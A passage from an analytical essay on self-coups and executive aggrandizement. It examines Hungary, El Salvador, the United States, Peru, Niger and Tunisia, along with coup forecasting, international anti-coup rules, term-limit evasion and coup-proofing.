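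Parliament also rewrote the election law. It cut the number of seats to 199, redrew the districts, abolished the second round of voting and gave extra list votes to parties that had already won a district. In 2014 Fidesz received under 45 percent of the list vote and won 133 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority.

Orbán's opponents objected most loudly to a law of March 2020 that let him govern by decree during the pandemic, with no end date. It looked more like a self-coup than anything he had done before. Parliament ended that state of emergency in June, although the government kept or regained wide emergency powers in later years. Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato use a model to suggest why such a retreat can help a leader. In their model, voters who feared the worst are relieved when he stops short of it, and some reward him. Nobody has shown that Orbán planned it this way, but a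 defense that relaxes when the leader gives back some power would have relaxed in June.

By January 2012, less than two years after the election, Orbán's majority had changed the court, the media regulator, the constitution, the judiciary and the electoral system. An alarm that compared Hungary with how it was in April 2010 would have gone off by then under almost any reasonable scoring. Freedom House did not downgrade Hungary until 2019.

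Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to the Tisza party of Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider. With nearly all votes counted, Tisza had 53 percent of the vote to Fidesz's 38 percent, according to OSW's *Elections in Hungary* (2026). The electoral system favored the winner, as it had in 2014, and on that count Tisza received 138 seats, more than the two thirds it needed to change the constitution. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) put preliminary turnout at a record 79.5 percent. Some Hungarians had doubted that Orbán would accept defeat, but he congratulated Magyar surprisingly early that night, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

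The alarm of 2012 would have been right that Orbán had removed most of the constraints on him between elections, but no one could have known from it whether those losses would add up to a democratic breakdown. It would have been false as a prediction that voters could never remove him. Brownlee and Miao make a good case that Hungary's elections stayed competitive enough for the country to count as a democracy, although Orbán kept a two-thirds majority in 2014 and 2018 with less than half of the vote.

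Magyar's victory also makes the baseline harder to choose. Sasipornkarn and Janjevic (2026) reported in *Hungary election* that he had promised sweeping reforms. If his majority replaces judges or officials whom Fidesz appointed, a scorer who measures from April 2026 will record a new leader removing constraints on his power, while one who measures from April 2010 may record a repair. Both would need to check who fills the posts and under what rules.

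### Why people who could resist often wait

A warning helps only if people act on it. In a coup, soldiers and officials can look to the president for orders, but when the president is the threat, judges, legislators, civil servants and citizens have to coordinate with one another.

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models this as a coordination problem. Leaders respect limits on their power only when it is in their interest, which requires that enough people would resist a violation together. In an example with invented numbers, Arvenia's president takes something worth 3 points from the judges. Judges and business owners can stop him if both resist, but each group loses 1 point by resisting.

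- If the judges stay quiet, they lose 3.
- If they resist alone, they fail and lose 4.
- If both groups resist, the judges lose only 1, but the business owners also lose 1, and they would have lost nothing by staying at home.

The owners have a reason to join only if they expect to be targeted later and trust the judges to help them in return. The president can weaken that reason by offering them a tax cut worth 2 points. Weingast emphasizes these asymmetries between groups because they make it hard for citizens to solve the problem without some shared focus.

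Groups can coordinate against a leader around a rule that everyone recognizes, because each group then knows the others have seen the violation and are likely to act. Everyone recognizes soldiers at the door of parliament as a violation, but some citizens see a new retirement age for judges as an attack on the courts while others see a pension reform, so it gives them no shared signal to act on. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) treats legal order as a coordination problem. On this view, a constitutional court is valuable partly because its ruling lets scattered people learn at the same moment that a limit has been crossed. A president who has packed the court can prevent that ruling or obtain one declaring that he has crossed no limit.

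In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding*, Haggard and Kaufman (2021) found something similar in sixteen countries. They attribute backsliding to polarization, the ruler's control of the legislature, and the incremental nature of abuses, and they write that small steps "divide and disorient oppositions".

It would be natural to conclude that voters simply fail to notice. Luo and Przeworski (2023), in *Democracy and its Vulnerabilities*, show that a democracy can erode even when they notice everything. Their voters have no attachment to democracy for its own sake. They want good policy now, and they value elections because they may want a better leader later. Grillo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Theories of Democratic Backsliding*, restate the central equation as

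φₜ = (1 − ρₜ)φₜ₋₁ + ρₜψ

Here φₜ is the chance that the incumbent stays in office in period t after voters withdraw their support. It starts at 0, as in a fair election. If he leaves the rules alone, ρₜ is 0 and φₜ stays the same. If he tilts them, ρₜ is 1 and φₜ takes a new value, ψ, which is random but never lower than the old one. Suppose φₜ rises from 0 to 0.2, then 0.35, then 0.6. Voters may have had good reasons to keep him each time, but if they now turn against him, they have only a 40 percent chance of removing him.

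Luo and Przeworski find two routes to backsliding. Citizens may like the incumbent so much that they knowingly let him weaken their power to remove him. Or they may oppose him whatever he does, so that he can stay in office only by backsliding. Democracy is safe when opposing politicians are neither very attractive nor very unattractive to citizens. To keep it safe, citizens must let a more appealing incumbent gain some security in office. A defense that tolerated no such gain could therefore do harm if it led him to believe that his opponents would treat him as a usurper however he behaved.

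Hungary's election shows a weakness in the equation, which treats the incumbent's advantage as a fixed chance of surviving a loss of support, however large the loss. Orbán's advantage helped him greatly when he had 45 percent of the vote and faced a divided opposition, but not when he trailed a single opponent by 15 points.

The other models that Grillo and colleagues review deal with particular parts of a defense. Howell, Shepsle and Wolton (2023) argue that a legislature would accept a first expansion of presidential power because legislators may want the president to have that power in a future emergency. The expanded power then becomes the starting point for the next proposal, so a legislature that rejects that proposal still leaves the president with more power than before the first expansion. The baseline moves with each step, as it does for an alarm that judges each act separately.

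In the model of Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg (2021), voters face either an ideologue who wants a big policy change or a "closet autocrat" who wants power for its own sake. Both may propose the same reform, the largest one that voters will accept, so voters cannot tell from the proposal which kind of leader they face. Voters accept larger reforms when they think autocrats are rare. Grillo and colleagues conclude that established democracies, where few people expect backsliding, are more vulnerable to it, all else equal. Svolik's finding that the risk of a takeover does not fall as a democracy ages fits this conclusion, although it has other explanations.

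In Michael Miller's (2021) model, an opposition leader sees imperfect evidence of a power grab and can call citizens into the streets. She takes office if they overthrow the incumbent, so she is tempted to call them out even when he has done nothing. The temptation grows as citizens become readier to mobilize, and incumbents who expect an uprising anyway attempt more power grabs. Opposition parties will always give some of the warnings about a president, but their stake in his fall is a reason to want warnings from people who gain nothing from it as well.

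There is little evidence for the models of courts and legislatures. Grillo and colleagues classified 37 empirical papers on backsliding, and only ten studied courts, parties or other elites as the restraining force. The other 27 studied voters, mostly through survey experiments. Researchers therefore know less about judges and legislators than about voters, even though judges and legislators have more chances to act and would usually have to respond first.

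### What coup forecasts learn to ignore

Statistical models that forecast coups show how a definition can keep the leader from being counted as a threat. A forecaster starts with a list of past coups. A program then compares the months or years before those coups with all other periods to find which conditions tended to come first.

Predictive Heuristics, a forecasting site, made its 2020 estimates using Powell and Thyne's coup lists, which include only attempts to unseat the executive. It trained random forests, which combine the results of many decision trees, on data from 1960 to 2018 about leaders, elections, ethnic groups, institutions and social conditions such as infant mortality. If a president shuts parliament and nobody tries to remove him, the data record no coup in his country that year, so the model learns to associate the conditions before a self-coup with safety.

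The choice of warning signs can make this worse. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* describes models tested on 150 countries between 1980 and 2024, and advises investors to watch whether a government can still pay its soldiers and satisfy its elites. That is sensible advice about coups, but a president who plans to close parliament has every reason to pay his officers on time and keep powerful people content, so his country's measured risk could fall while he prepares.

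Forecasters can correct much of this for self-coups by including them in the list of events they study. The newest version of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* contains 1,161 events up to early 2026, including self-coups. *Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, a 2025 conference paper, presents separate monthly forecasts for coups and self-coups, drawing on more than 2,000 regime changes over 230 years. Forecasters can train a program on what happened before a self-coup because it has a date, which executive aggrandizement usually lacks.

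V-Dem's forecasters track changes in a country's type of regime, so they don't need to identify a decisive act. In *Varieties of Forecasts*, Morgan, Beger and Glynn (2019) estimated the risk of an "adverse regime transition" within two years for 169 countries, and gave Hungary and Poland as recent examples. *V-Forecast* explains that the project places each country in one of four classes: liberal democracy, electoral democracy, electoral autocracy or closed autocracy. Any drop to a lower class from one year to the next counts as an adverse transition, whether soldiers or an elected leader caused it.

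This forecast is much closer to the alarm with a fixed baseline, because the boundaries between classes do not move and small losses can eventually move a country into a different class. But a leader can remove many constraints before that happens, and the forecast does not show whether the threat comes from the army or the president. It also depends on the expert ratings that Little and Meng dispute.

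Any such forecast is hard to act on because transitions are rare. Morgan and colleagues put the average chance of one at about 4 percent over two years. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose a model catches 80 percent of transitions and wrongly flags 10 percent of the countries that will not have one. Among 1,000 forecasts, it would flag 32 of the 40 real transitions and 96 of the other 960 cases, so three quarters of its warnings would be false. That may be acceptable if a warning leads to closer scrutiny, but not if it leads someone to remove an elected president.

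Some forecasts of democratic decline have been too gloomy and others too hopeful. *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors American democracy, proposes a correction for experts' pessimism. In *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy*, Cincotta (2021) reviews forecasts for 2010 to 2020 that he and a colleague made in 2007 with a simple statistical model and population projections. He concedes that they expected too much liberalization. Still, the president does not decide who reads public forecasts, which gives them a clear advantage over the office in Arvenia.

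### Does a takeover have to be slow?

A gradual takeover is hard to notice, but some elected leaders have moved quickly and still done nothing that an anti-coup defense would detect. In El Salvador, President Nayib Bukele's party won two thirds of the legislature in 2021. On its first day, 1 May, the new assembly dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the constitutional chamber. By September the replacement judges had ruled that Bukele could seek a second consecutive term, although the constitution appeared to forbid it. He won that term in 2024, and in 2025 his legislators abolished the limit on re-election.

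In *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, McKenzie Carrier and Thomas Carothers compared Donald Trump's second administration with other recent cases and singled out its speed as unusual. Within his first week, for example, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In February 2025 he ordered independent regulatory agencies to submit their major rules to the White House for review.

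As with Hungary's judges, winning in court did not reverse the removal of the inspectors general. A federal judge found in September 2025 that Trump had dismissed them unlawfully, but declined to put them back in office. Courts work one case at a time and often take months, so a president who acts on many fronts at once can get well ahead of them. A yearly alarm would probably have fired in 2025, so moving fast is a disadvantage for a leader if someone is measuring the pace. Anti-coup defenses were not measuring it, because nobody was trying to remove the president.

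Changes made quickly can also be easier to block or undo. Orbán worked mainly through statutes and a new constitution, which his successors need votes to undo. Trump has worked largely through executive orders and dismissals, which need no vote in Congress but can often be reversed by the next president. Courts have blocked some of his measures before they took effect. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the National Guard in Illinois while a legal challenge continued. The American case is therefore evidence that aggrandizement can be fast, but not that a fast attempt will succeed. By July 2026, Carothers (2026) was describing "democratic erosion" with "mounting and likely lasting effects" on American power in *The Effects of U.S. Democratic Backsliding on U.S. Power*. This is a serious charge, but not a claim that democracy has broken down.

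The Trump administration rejects this whole description. In his inaugural address, Trump called his election a mandate to reverse his predecessors' betrayals of the public. His order on regulatory agencies argues on constitutional grounds that agencies are more accountable to the public when the president supervises them, because voters elect him and not the regulators. This argument has some substance. American lawyers debated presidential control of agencies long before Trump, he had promised many of these changes in his campaign, and a president who could not direct the executive branch would have trouble keeping any promise to voters.

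But a mandate to pursue a policy does not include every power that would make the policy easier. Congress also has a mandate, and its law on inspectors general bound Trump whatever the voters thought of him. Nor can winning one election justify weakening the checks that keep the next one fair. (Trump won 49.8 percent of the popular vote in 2024, but the argument would be the same if he had won 60.)

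A leader's claim to a mandate can persuade even people who voted against him. Grossman, Kronick and colleagues (2022) asked Americans about a governor who improperly appoints a judge to a state supreme court. According to Grillo and colleagues' summary of the results, some voters deferred to the governor because he had won a majority, even when he belonged to the opposing party. An elected president can count on this kind of deference, unlike a colonel who has just staged a coup, and it may keep citizens from resisting even when they have seen everything the president has done.

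## Do anti-coup laws and treaties cover leaders who seize more power?

Arvenia's president does not command foreign governments, so they could punish him when his own guard and intelligence service would not. But their rules against coups mostly protect him too. United States law penalizes only the removal of an elected leader. The treaties of the Americas and Africa also cover some ways a leader can hold on to power, but their signatories have seldom enforced those parts.

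### American aid law

According to Lawfare's *The Complexities of Calling a Coup a Coup*, Congress provided in 1984 that El Salvador would lose US aid if a military coup or decree deposed its president, and in December 1985 it extended the rule to every recipient. The rule, now Section 7008 of the yearly foreign aid act, cuts off direct aid to a country's government if a military coup or decree has removed the "duly elected head of government", or if the military played a decisive role in a coup or decree that did so.

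The section does not apply to a president who closes parliament, because he has not deposed a head of government. It mentions decrees, but covers only those that remove the head of government. The United States never invoked the section even over President Saied's 2021 power grab in Tunisia, which did remove a prime minister. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Do About Coups* describes how Congress widened the wording in 2010 and 2012, but both changes only added more kinds of coup.

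The statute does not define "duly elected", and officials have used that gap when deciding whether the law applies to a coup. In 2009 President Mamadou Tandja of Niger dissolved parliament and the constitutional court, then gave himself three more years through a referendum. Soldiers overthrew him in February 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), the State Department did not invoke Section 7008 and noted that Tandja had extended his rule "extrajudicially", which suggested that he was no longer duly elected. The department still suspended aid, but on terms that let it restart programs when it chose. On this reading, a president who overstays loses the law's protection, but the law does not penalize him while he remains in office.

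The United States did apply the section to Guinea after the army removed Alpha Condé in 2021, although he too had changed the constitution to stay in power. This may be because Condé had stood for re-election under his new constitution, while Tandja had not. If so, the law still fully protects a president who changes the constitution and then holds an election.

In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service listed questions for legislators, including whether the section should also cover a civilian leader who bypasses term limits. The U.S. Congress does not seem to have taken this up. The House passed a text with the old wording in January 2026, and that year's foreign aid act became law in February.

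Even if Section 7008 covered leaders who seize more power, the penalty would not be severe. In practice the section mostly suspends military assistance, while much humanitarian, health and counterterrorism aid can continue. It also sets no deadline for deciding whether a coup has happened.

### Peru in 1992

The Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body for the Western Hemisphere, started with broader wording. Its *AG/RES. 1080 (XXI-O/91)* (1991), usually called Resolution 1080, applies to a "sudden or irregular interruption" of either the democratic institutional process or the elected government's legitimate exercise of power. It therefore covers a president who interrupts the democratic process by closing Congress, as well as a coup that stops the government from exercising power. When an interruption occurs, the secretary general must call a meeting of the members' ambassadors,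 and foreign ministers or the General Assembly must meet within ten days. The resolution prescribes no penalties and leaves the ministers to decide on them.

The OAS's first case was Haiti, where soldiers overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in September 1991. The ministers recommended a trade embargo within ten days.

On 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress. He also suspended the constitution and began to purge the courts, all with the army's support. Polls showed that most Peruvians approved. The foreign ministers of the Organization of American States met eight days later, deplored what he had done, called for a return to democracy and sent a mission to Lima. They did not recommend an embargo, but the United States suspended most new aid, and international lenders held back loans that Peru badly needed.

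The pressure had some effect. In May, Fujimori went to an OAS meeting in the Bahamas and promised to hold elections for a new congress that would also write a constitution. Peruvians voted in November, sooner than he had first proposed. Several major parties boycotted the election, and his supporters won a majority of the seats. The ministers closed the case in December.

But Fujimori kept most of the power he had seized. The Congress he had closed and most of the judges he had dismissed never returned. The 1993 constitution allowed him to run for re-election, which the old one had forbidden, and he won in 1995. He then argued that his first term did not count because it had begun under the old constitution, and ran again in 2000. He resigned that November during a bribery scandal.

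Foreign governments got Peru to elect a legislature but did not restore the limits on its president. Their threat to Peru's finances probably mattered more than the resolution, though the resolution did bring them together within days. In the month they closed the case, OAS members agreed to an amendment that let them suspend a member country, but only if someone had overthrown its democratic government by force, which Fujimori had not done.

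### Interruption and alteration

The OAS adopted the *Inter-American Democratic Charter* (2001) in Lima after Fujimori's fall, and appears to have written it with him in mind. The Charter covers both an "unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order" and an "unconstitutional alteration of the constitutional regime" that seriously impairs that order. An alteration could include much of what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement.

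An "alteration" and an "interruption" lead to different consequences. If members find an alteration, Article 20 lets them assess it together and try diplomacy. Article 21 allows suspension only after an interruption, and only if diplomacy has failed and two thirds of the member states vote for it. A dozen of the roughly 35 members can therefore block a suspension. The word "unconstitutional" matters too, because if a president's allies amend the constitution by its own procedure before he acts, he can deny that anything unconstitutional has happened.

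The charter also offers help before a crisis, but mainly to the executive. Article 17 lets a government ask the OAS for assistance if it thinks its legitimate exercise of power is at risk. Article 18 requires the government's consent before the OAS can send a mission. Arvenia's president could therefore request help against the colonels, but he could also refuse a mission after locking the doors of parliament. The speaker of parliament could not request assistance herself, though she might persuade another member state or the secretary general to raise the matter under Article 20. *In Defense of Democracy* (2004), a law review article, notes that political actors can also appeal to other parts of the charter, which describe democracy as much more than free elections. Article 3, for example, lists the separation of powers among its essential elements.

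The OAS has suspended only Honduras under Article 21, in 2009, after the coup against President Zelaya. In 2018, a resolution that found an unconstitutional alteration in Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro passed with 19 votes, but suspension would have needed 24.

### The African rules

Africa's governments began with a narrower text, a framework for responding to unconstitutional changes of government. Members of the Organization of African Unity (OAU), the African Union's predecessor, adopted it at a summit in Togo in July 2000. OAU's *Lome Declaration* (2000) opens with grave concern about a resurgence of coups. A companion text, OAU's *Decision on Unconstitutional Changes of Government in Africa*, records that members chose to "restrict the definition" to four situations. Three are the overthrow of an elected government by coup-makers, by mercenaries or by rebels. The fourth is an incumbent's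 refusal to hand over power after losing a free election.

That fourth item does cover a sitting leader, and the African Union (AU) has acted on it. When Laurent Gbagbo of Côte d'Ivoire refused to accept defeat in 2010, the AU suspended the country within days. But the item applies only after a leader loses an election, so it doesn't cover leaders who make sure they cannot lose.

The African Union's *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance*, adopted in 2007, added a fifth item to deal with this. Article 23(5) covers any amendment of the constitution or other legal instruments that infringes the principles of democratic change of government. Of these rules, it goes furthest toward treating a formally legal change as a possible offense.

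A president's lawyers could still argue that Article 23 does not apply. It describes the five items on its list as "illegal means of accessing or maintaining power", so they could say that an amendment passed by the correct procedure is not an illegal means. Article 23(5) also does not mention term limits. The charter requires that amendments rest on national consensus, obtained by referendum if necessary, but a president who controls the media and the electoral commission can usually win a referendum. Closing parliament is not on the list either, although the words "inter alia" allow for other offenses.

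Applied to Arvenia, the texts give these results:

| Rule | Colonels overthrow the president | The president closes parliament | Parliament lengthens his term | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 7008 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | The United States government |
| Resolution 1080 | Covered | Covered | Doubtful | OAS governments |
| Democratic Charter | Covered | Covered | Only if the change is unconstitutional | OAS governments |
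| Lomé Declaration | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | African governments |
| African Charter | Covered | Not by name | Covered if it infringes democratic change of government | African governments |

### How presidents evade term limits

The column on longer terms matters because presidents now stay on by legal means. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) examined every country that had presidential term limits at any time after 2000, except a few they excluded as very small or unusual. They found 234 cases in 106 countries where a president's final permitted term ran out before August 2018. For each country, they wrote a memo on whether presidents had tried to stay in office, how they tried, and what happened.

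The paper counts 60 attempts to stay in office, 40 of which succeeded. That is about a quarter of the 234 occasions, although the paper's summary says that a third of the presidents who reached the end of their terms tried. In 46 of the 60 attempts, the leader had first come to power in a democratic election. None of the 60 attempts ignored the constitution outright.

| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
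|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Having courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |

Presidents who proposed abolishing term limits succeeded all 16 times, while those who asked for one more term failed 11 times out of 15. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that only very powerful presidents try for abolition. They also had to judge what counted as a failed attempt. They included Frederick Chiluba of Zambia, who dropped an amendment the day before it was due in parliament, but not Cristina Fernández de Kirchner of Argentina, whose supporters suggested a third term that she never took up.

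Courts rarely helped to enforce presidential term limits. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* credits only one national court, Colombia's, with stopping an attempt to evade them, and finds that courts played some part in 30 percent of the successful attempts. Popular resistance defeated most of the amendments that failed.

None of these 60 attempts would have triggered Section 7008 by itself. Even if Article 23(5) of the African Charter bound every country in the study, it would most clearly cover the 45 attempts that relied on an amendment or a new constitution. It less clearly covers a president who gets a friendly court to reinterpret term limits, as Bukele did in El Salvador, because the constitution's text stays the same.

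### Niger and the Central African Republic

Two events in the same week of 2023 show how differently outside bodies treat coups and term extensions. On 26 July, Niger's presidential guard detained President Mohamed Bazoum, and the army backed the guard. On 30 July, voters in the Central African Republic approved a new constitution that removed the two-term limit and extended the presidential term from five years to seven. The constitutional court had blocked an earlier step toward that constitution, after which President Faustin-Archange Touadéra forced out the court's head.

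On the day of the referendum, the leaders of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, held an emergency summit on Niger, where they closed borders, froze assets and threatened to use force. The AU suspended Niger in August. The United States moved more slowly, and Lawfare explained that officials avoided the word "coup" mainly because of Section 7008, although the law depends on the facts, not the label. *The United States Designates the Overthrow of Niger's Government a Coup d'État* (2024) covers the formal finding that U.S. officials made in October.

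The Central African Republic belongs to the AU, not ECOWAS, and the AU did not suspend it. President Touadéra won a third term in December 2025.

The penalties did not restore Bazoum, and ECOWAS lifted most of its sanctions in early 2024. A rule that covered Touadéra might have failed just as badly. But Niger's generals faced closed borders and months of isolation, while Touadéra faced almost no consequences abroad.

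### When the enforcers are other presidents

Section 7008 and the Lomé Declaration fail to restrain a leader like Touadéra because they leave him out. However determined an official was, she could not use either text against a president for lengthening his own term. New wording could correct that. (Rules written for AI systems will have the same gap if their authors copy a definition of "coup" from these texts.)

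The African Charter fails for another reason. Its wording gives the AU at least an arguable case against such a president, but the AU appears never to have suspended a government under Article 23(5). Other presidents and their envoys would have to enforce it. A president who votes to punish a coup makes one less attractive to his own officers, but a vote to punish a term extension may rule out something that he or an ally wants to do.

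Some leaders in the African Union (AU) have extended their own time in office. Rwanda amended its constitution in 2015 so that Paul Kagame could remain president, possibly until 2034, and he chaired the AU in 2018. In 2015, West African leaders considered limiting every president in ECOWAS to two terms, but they dropped the proposal after Togo and the Gambia, which had no such limits, objected.

Presidents do sometimes punish one another. ECOWAS suspended Niger in October 2009, while Tandja was still in power, over how he had extended his rule. The AU suspended Niger only the following February, after soldiers had removed him. Tandja had dissolved a court that ruled against him, and Gbagbo had stayed in office after losing an election, both breaches that other governments could easily recognize. When an amendment passes by the correct procedure, those governments have an excuse to do nothing.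 Wiebusch and Murray, in *Presidential Term Limits and the African Union*, try to remove that excuse by classing the manipulation of term limits as an "undemocratic change of the constitution", a category that doesn't require showing that anyone broke the law.

### Would a wider rule veto lawful change?

A rule broad enough to cover amendments would let foreign governments judge how a country changes its own constitution. Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, describe a term limit as a commitment a political community makes to restrict its own ability to keep a popular leader. The community can reasonably want to revise that commitment later. Many South Koreans, for example, think a single five-year term is too short to govern well.

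It is also hard to say from abroad when a revision goes too far. Colombia's constitutional court let President Álvaro Uribe serve a second term and later refused him a third. The court knew the country's institutions well, and a committee of foreign ministers could not easily have drawn the same line. In Rwanda, Kagame's amendment passed both chambers by the required three-quarters majority and then won 98.9 percent of the vote in a referendum. That result suggests a lack of open competition more than a free choice, but nobody could show this from the amendment itself.

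This objection is convincing against a rule that bans longer terms or repeated re-election, but weaker against one that only prevents the sitting president from benefiting. Under South Korea's constitution, for example, an amendment that lengthens the presidential term or permits re-election does not apply to the president in office when it is proposed. A treaty with the same condition would let each country choose its own limits. It would still have covered most of the attempts that Versteeg and colleagues found, because the incumbent was the intended beneficiary in 54 of the 60. Foreign governments would need to check only who was in office and when the change took effect.

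Soldiers could also treat a finding against a president as permission to remove him. The State Department came close to giving Niger's officers that excuse when it said, after their coup, that Tandja had extended his rule outside the law. A wider rule would therefore have to penalize a president for overstaying while keeping the full penalty for anyone who overthrows him.

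## Do measures that protect a leader from coups make a self-coup easier?

A defense can fail to guard against a self-coup without making one easier. If Arvenia's anti-coup office watches only the colonels, the president is as free to close parliament as he would be without the office. To show that the office helps him, we would need evidence that it makes him more likely to attempt a takeover or more likely to succeed.

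Laws, treaties and forecasts that leave out the incumbent are evidence that anti-coup measures ignore him, but not that they help him. Whether they help him depends largely on how soldiers respond when a president gives them an unlawful order, and on whether coup-proofing changes that response. Some evidence, mostly from Tunisia and from comparisons of new democracies, suggests that it does, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

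### What coup-proofing does

James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria held on to power in a region where officers had often overthrown governments. They gave the most sensitive commands to relatives and members of their own community, and built a second armed force beside the regular army. They also ran several security agencies that watched the officers and one another and reported separately to the ruler.

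All three regimes were still in power when Quinlivan wrote, so his comparison cannot show that these methods kept them there. De Bruin (2021) makes the same criticism of many earlier studies of counterbalancing in *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her book on coups. She used more than 2,200 documents and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, and compared failed coups with successful ones.

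De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) finds that coups are less likely to succeed against a ruler who has rival security forces, mainly because some soldiers then have a reason to resist. But such rulers do not face fewer attempts, and creating a new force raises the odds of an attempt in the following year. Powell's *Coups and Conflict* (2012) reached a more favorable conclusion from data on 1961 to 2008, but it tested a wider set of methods, including higher military spending.

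Arvenia's president could use the same methods to close parliament, and he would need less from them than the colonels need for a coup. The colonels need most of the army to join them or stand aside. He needs one unit that will lock the chamber and no other unit willing to unlock it. A separate presidential guard can supply the first unit. If he has promoted only loyal officers, fewer commanders are likely to refuse him, and if his agents monitor the rest, he can find out who they are before he gives the order. (The South Korean command that watched officers joined in Yoon's martial law.)

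Purges may also discourage civilians from resisting. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that removing senior officers can deter later unrest because it shows opponents that the government can identify and remove powerful people. Similarly, a judge would be more likely to believe that a president could dismiss her if he had just dismissed the head of the army.

Counterbalancing could also work against the leader. If the guard locks the chamber, an army general who resents the guard has the troops and a motive to reopen it. De Bruin's data can't show which effect is larger, because she studied traditional military coups and says her book does not cover self-coups. Crouch and Sperfeldt (2025), in *Constitutional Coup-Proofing*, also exclude self-coups, naming Tunisia in 2021 as an example, although they acknowledge that self-coups are becoming more common.

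### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler needs an army strong enough to defeat his enemies, but an army that strong can also remove him. A weak army is less likely to overthrow him, but it may lose to an invader or a rebel movement. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and rulers coup-proof their armies to try to escape it.

The early United States chose to keep its army weak. Powell recounts that the Continental Army shrank to 700 men within six months of the end of the Revolutionary War, and soon afterwards to 80 privates and some officers who guarded military stores. Elbridge Gerry, a future vice president, argued that standing armies in peacetime were dangerous to the liberties of a free people.

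A chapter of McMahon's *Protecting the State* (2015), written with Branislav Slantchev, challenges the usual account of the dilemma. Officers who seize power during a war also inherit the war, so a grave threat gives them a reason to stay loyal. A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always keep them loyal with some mix of rewards and limits, although the army may fight less well as a result. Coups become likely when the generals know more about the threat than he does. If it is milder than he believes, they have less reason to be loyal than he expects.

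McMahon and Slantchev improve the theory of when armies rebel, but their model, like the old dilemma, includes only the ruler, his army and their enemies. In a democracy, parliament, the courts and the voters are also at risk, because a president with a strong army that always obeys him can use it against them. Making soldiers more loyal to the president protects him from a coup but may increase this danger. Gerry wanted a small army to protect everyone's liberty, but even a small army may be enough for a self-coup, since closing a parliament takes far fewer soldiers than fighting a war.

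### When rulers purge their officers

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that a ruler does better to purge the army when its officers are temporarily weak than when he most fears a coup. Officers can see a purge coming, so starting one while they are strong may cause the coup he fears.

Sudduth sets this out as a game in two periods. Officers who attempt a coup now succeed with probability p₁. If they wait, and the ruler leaves them alone, their chance later will be p₂. A purge of size c reduces that later chance to p₂/(1 + c). The officers put up with the purge as long as waiting leaves them no worse off than striking now, so the largest one they will tolerate is

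c* = p₂/p₁ − 1

Suppose the officers are disorganized and have a 20 percent chance of carrying out a successful coup today, but expect a 50 percent chance next year. Then c* is 1.5, and a purge of that size cuts next year's chance to 20 percent. This prolongs the officers' temporary weakness without giving them a reason to act. The ruler will carry out the purge if it doesn't harm him too much. If the officers are stronger now than they will be later, a purge gains him nothing, because they attempt a coup immediately.

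To test this, Sudduth used news reports and histories to record political purges of officers and security chiefs under 438 leaders in 111 autocracies from 1969 to 2003. Purges occurred in 320 of the 3,200 leader-years. Rulers who had just taken power in a coup were less likely than others to be overthrown in another during their first few years, apparently because everyone had just seen how much armed support they had. For about six years, they were also more likely than others to purge. Rulers who had come to power in other ways purged least at the start, when their risk of a coup was highest. More generally, rulers purged more, and removed higher-ranking officers, when the risk of a coup fell below its usual level for their country.

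That last result depends on Sudduth's statistical estimates of coup risk, since nobody can observe the risk directly. Still, the pattern suggests how an anti-coup defense could help an incumbent even if he never uses it against parliament. A defense that works weakens the officers for a time, which is when rulers tend to purge them. The incumbent can then fill the army with people who owe him their careers.

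A failed coup can create the same opportunity, as Sudduth argued in a doctoral thesis published under an earlier name, *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships* (Koga, 2013). Turkey is a good example. After part of the army failed to overthrow President Erdoğan in July 2016, he purged the military and the public service, arrested political opponents and shut down media organizations, as De Bruin notes. His government held the 2017 referendum on a presidential system during the state of emergency. He had been weakening the courts for years before the coup attempt, so it probably sped up his takeover more than it caused it.

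### Tunisia in 2021

Sudduth's theory is about rulers who fear their officers, but Tunisia's president carried out his self-coup with the help of an army that earlier rulers had already made harmless.

Habib Bourguiba and then Zine El Abidine Ben Ali ruled Tunisia as autocrats from independence in 1956 until 2011. Both kept the army small, poor and out of politics, and Ben Ali relied on the police. In 1991 his interior ministry accused more than 200 soldiers of plotting a coup, and its agents tortured many of them. When mass protests broke out in the winter of 2010–11, the army did not save him, and it then supported the transition to democracy.

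Kais Saied, a constitutional scholar without a party, won Tunisia's presidency in 2019. He shared power with a prime minister and a divided parliament, and they were soon in open conflict. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Grewal 2024) describes how Saied courted the armed forces before he moved against his rivals. He appointed a military doctor as health minister, put the army in charge of the Covid-19 response, and promoted the top officers to ranks that Tunisian officers had rarely held.

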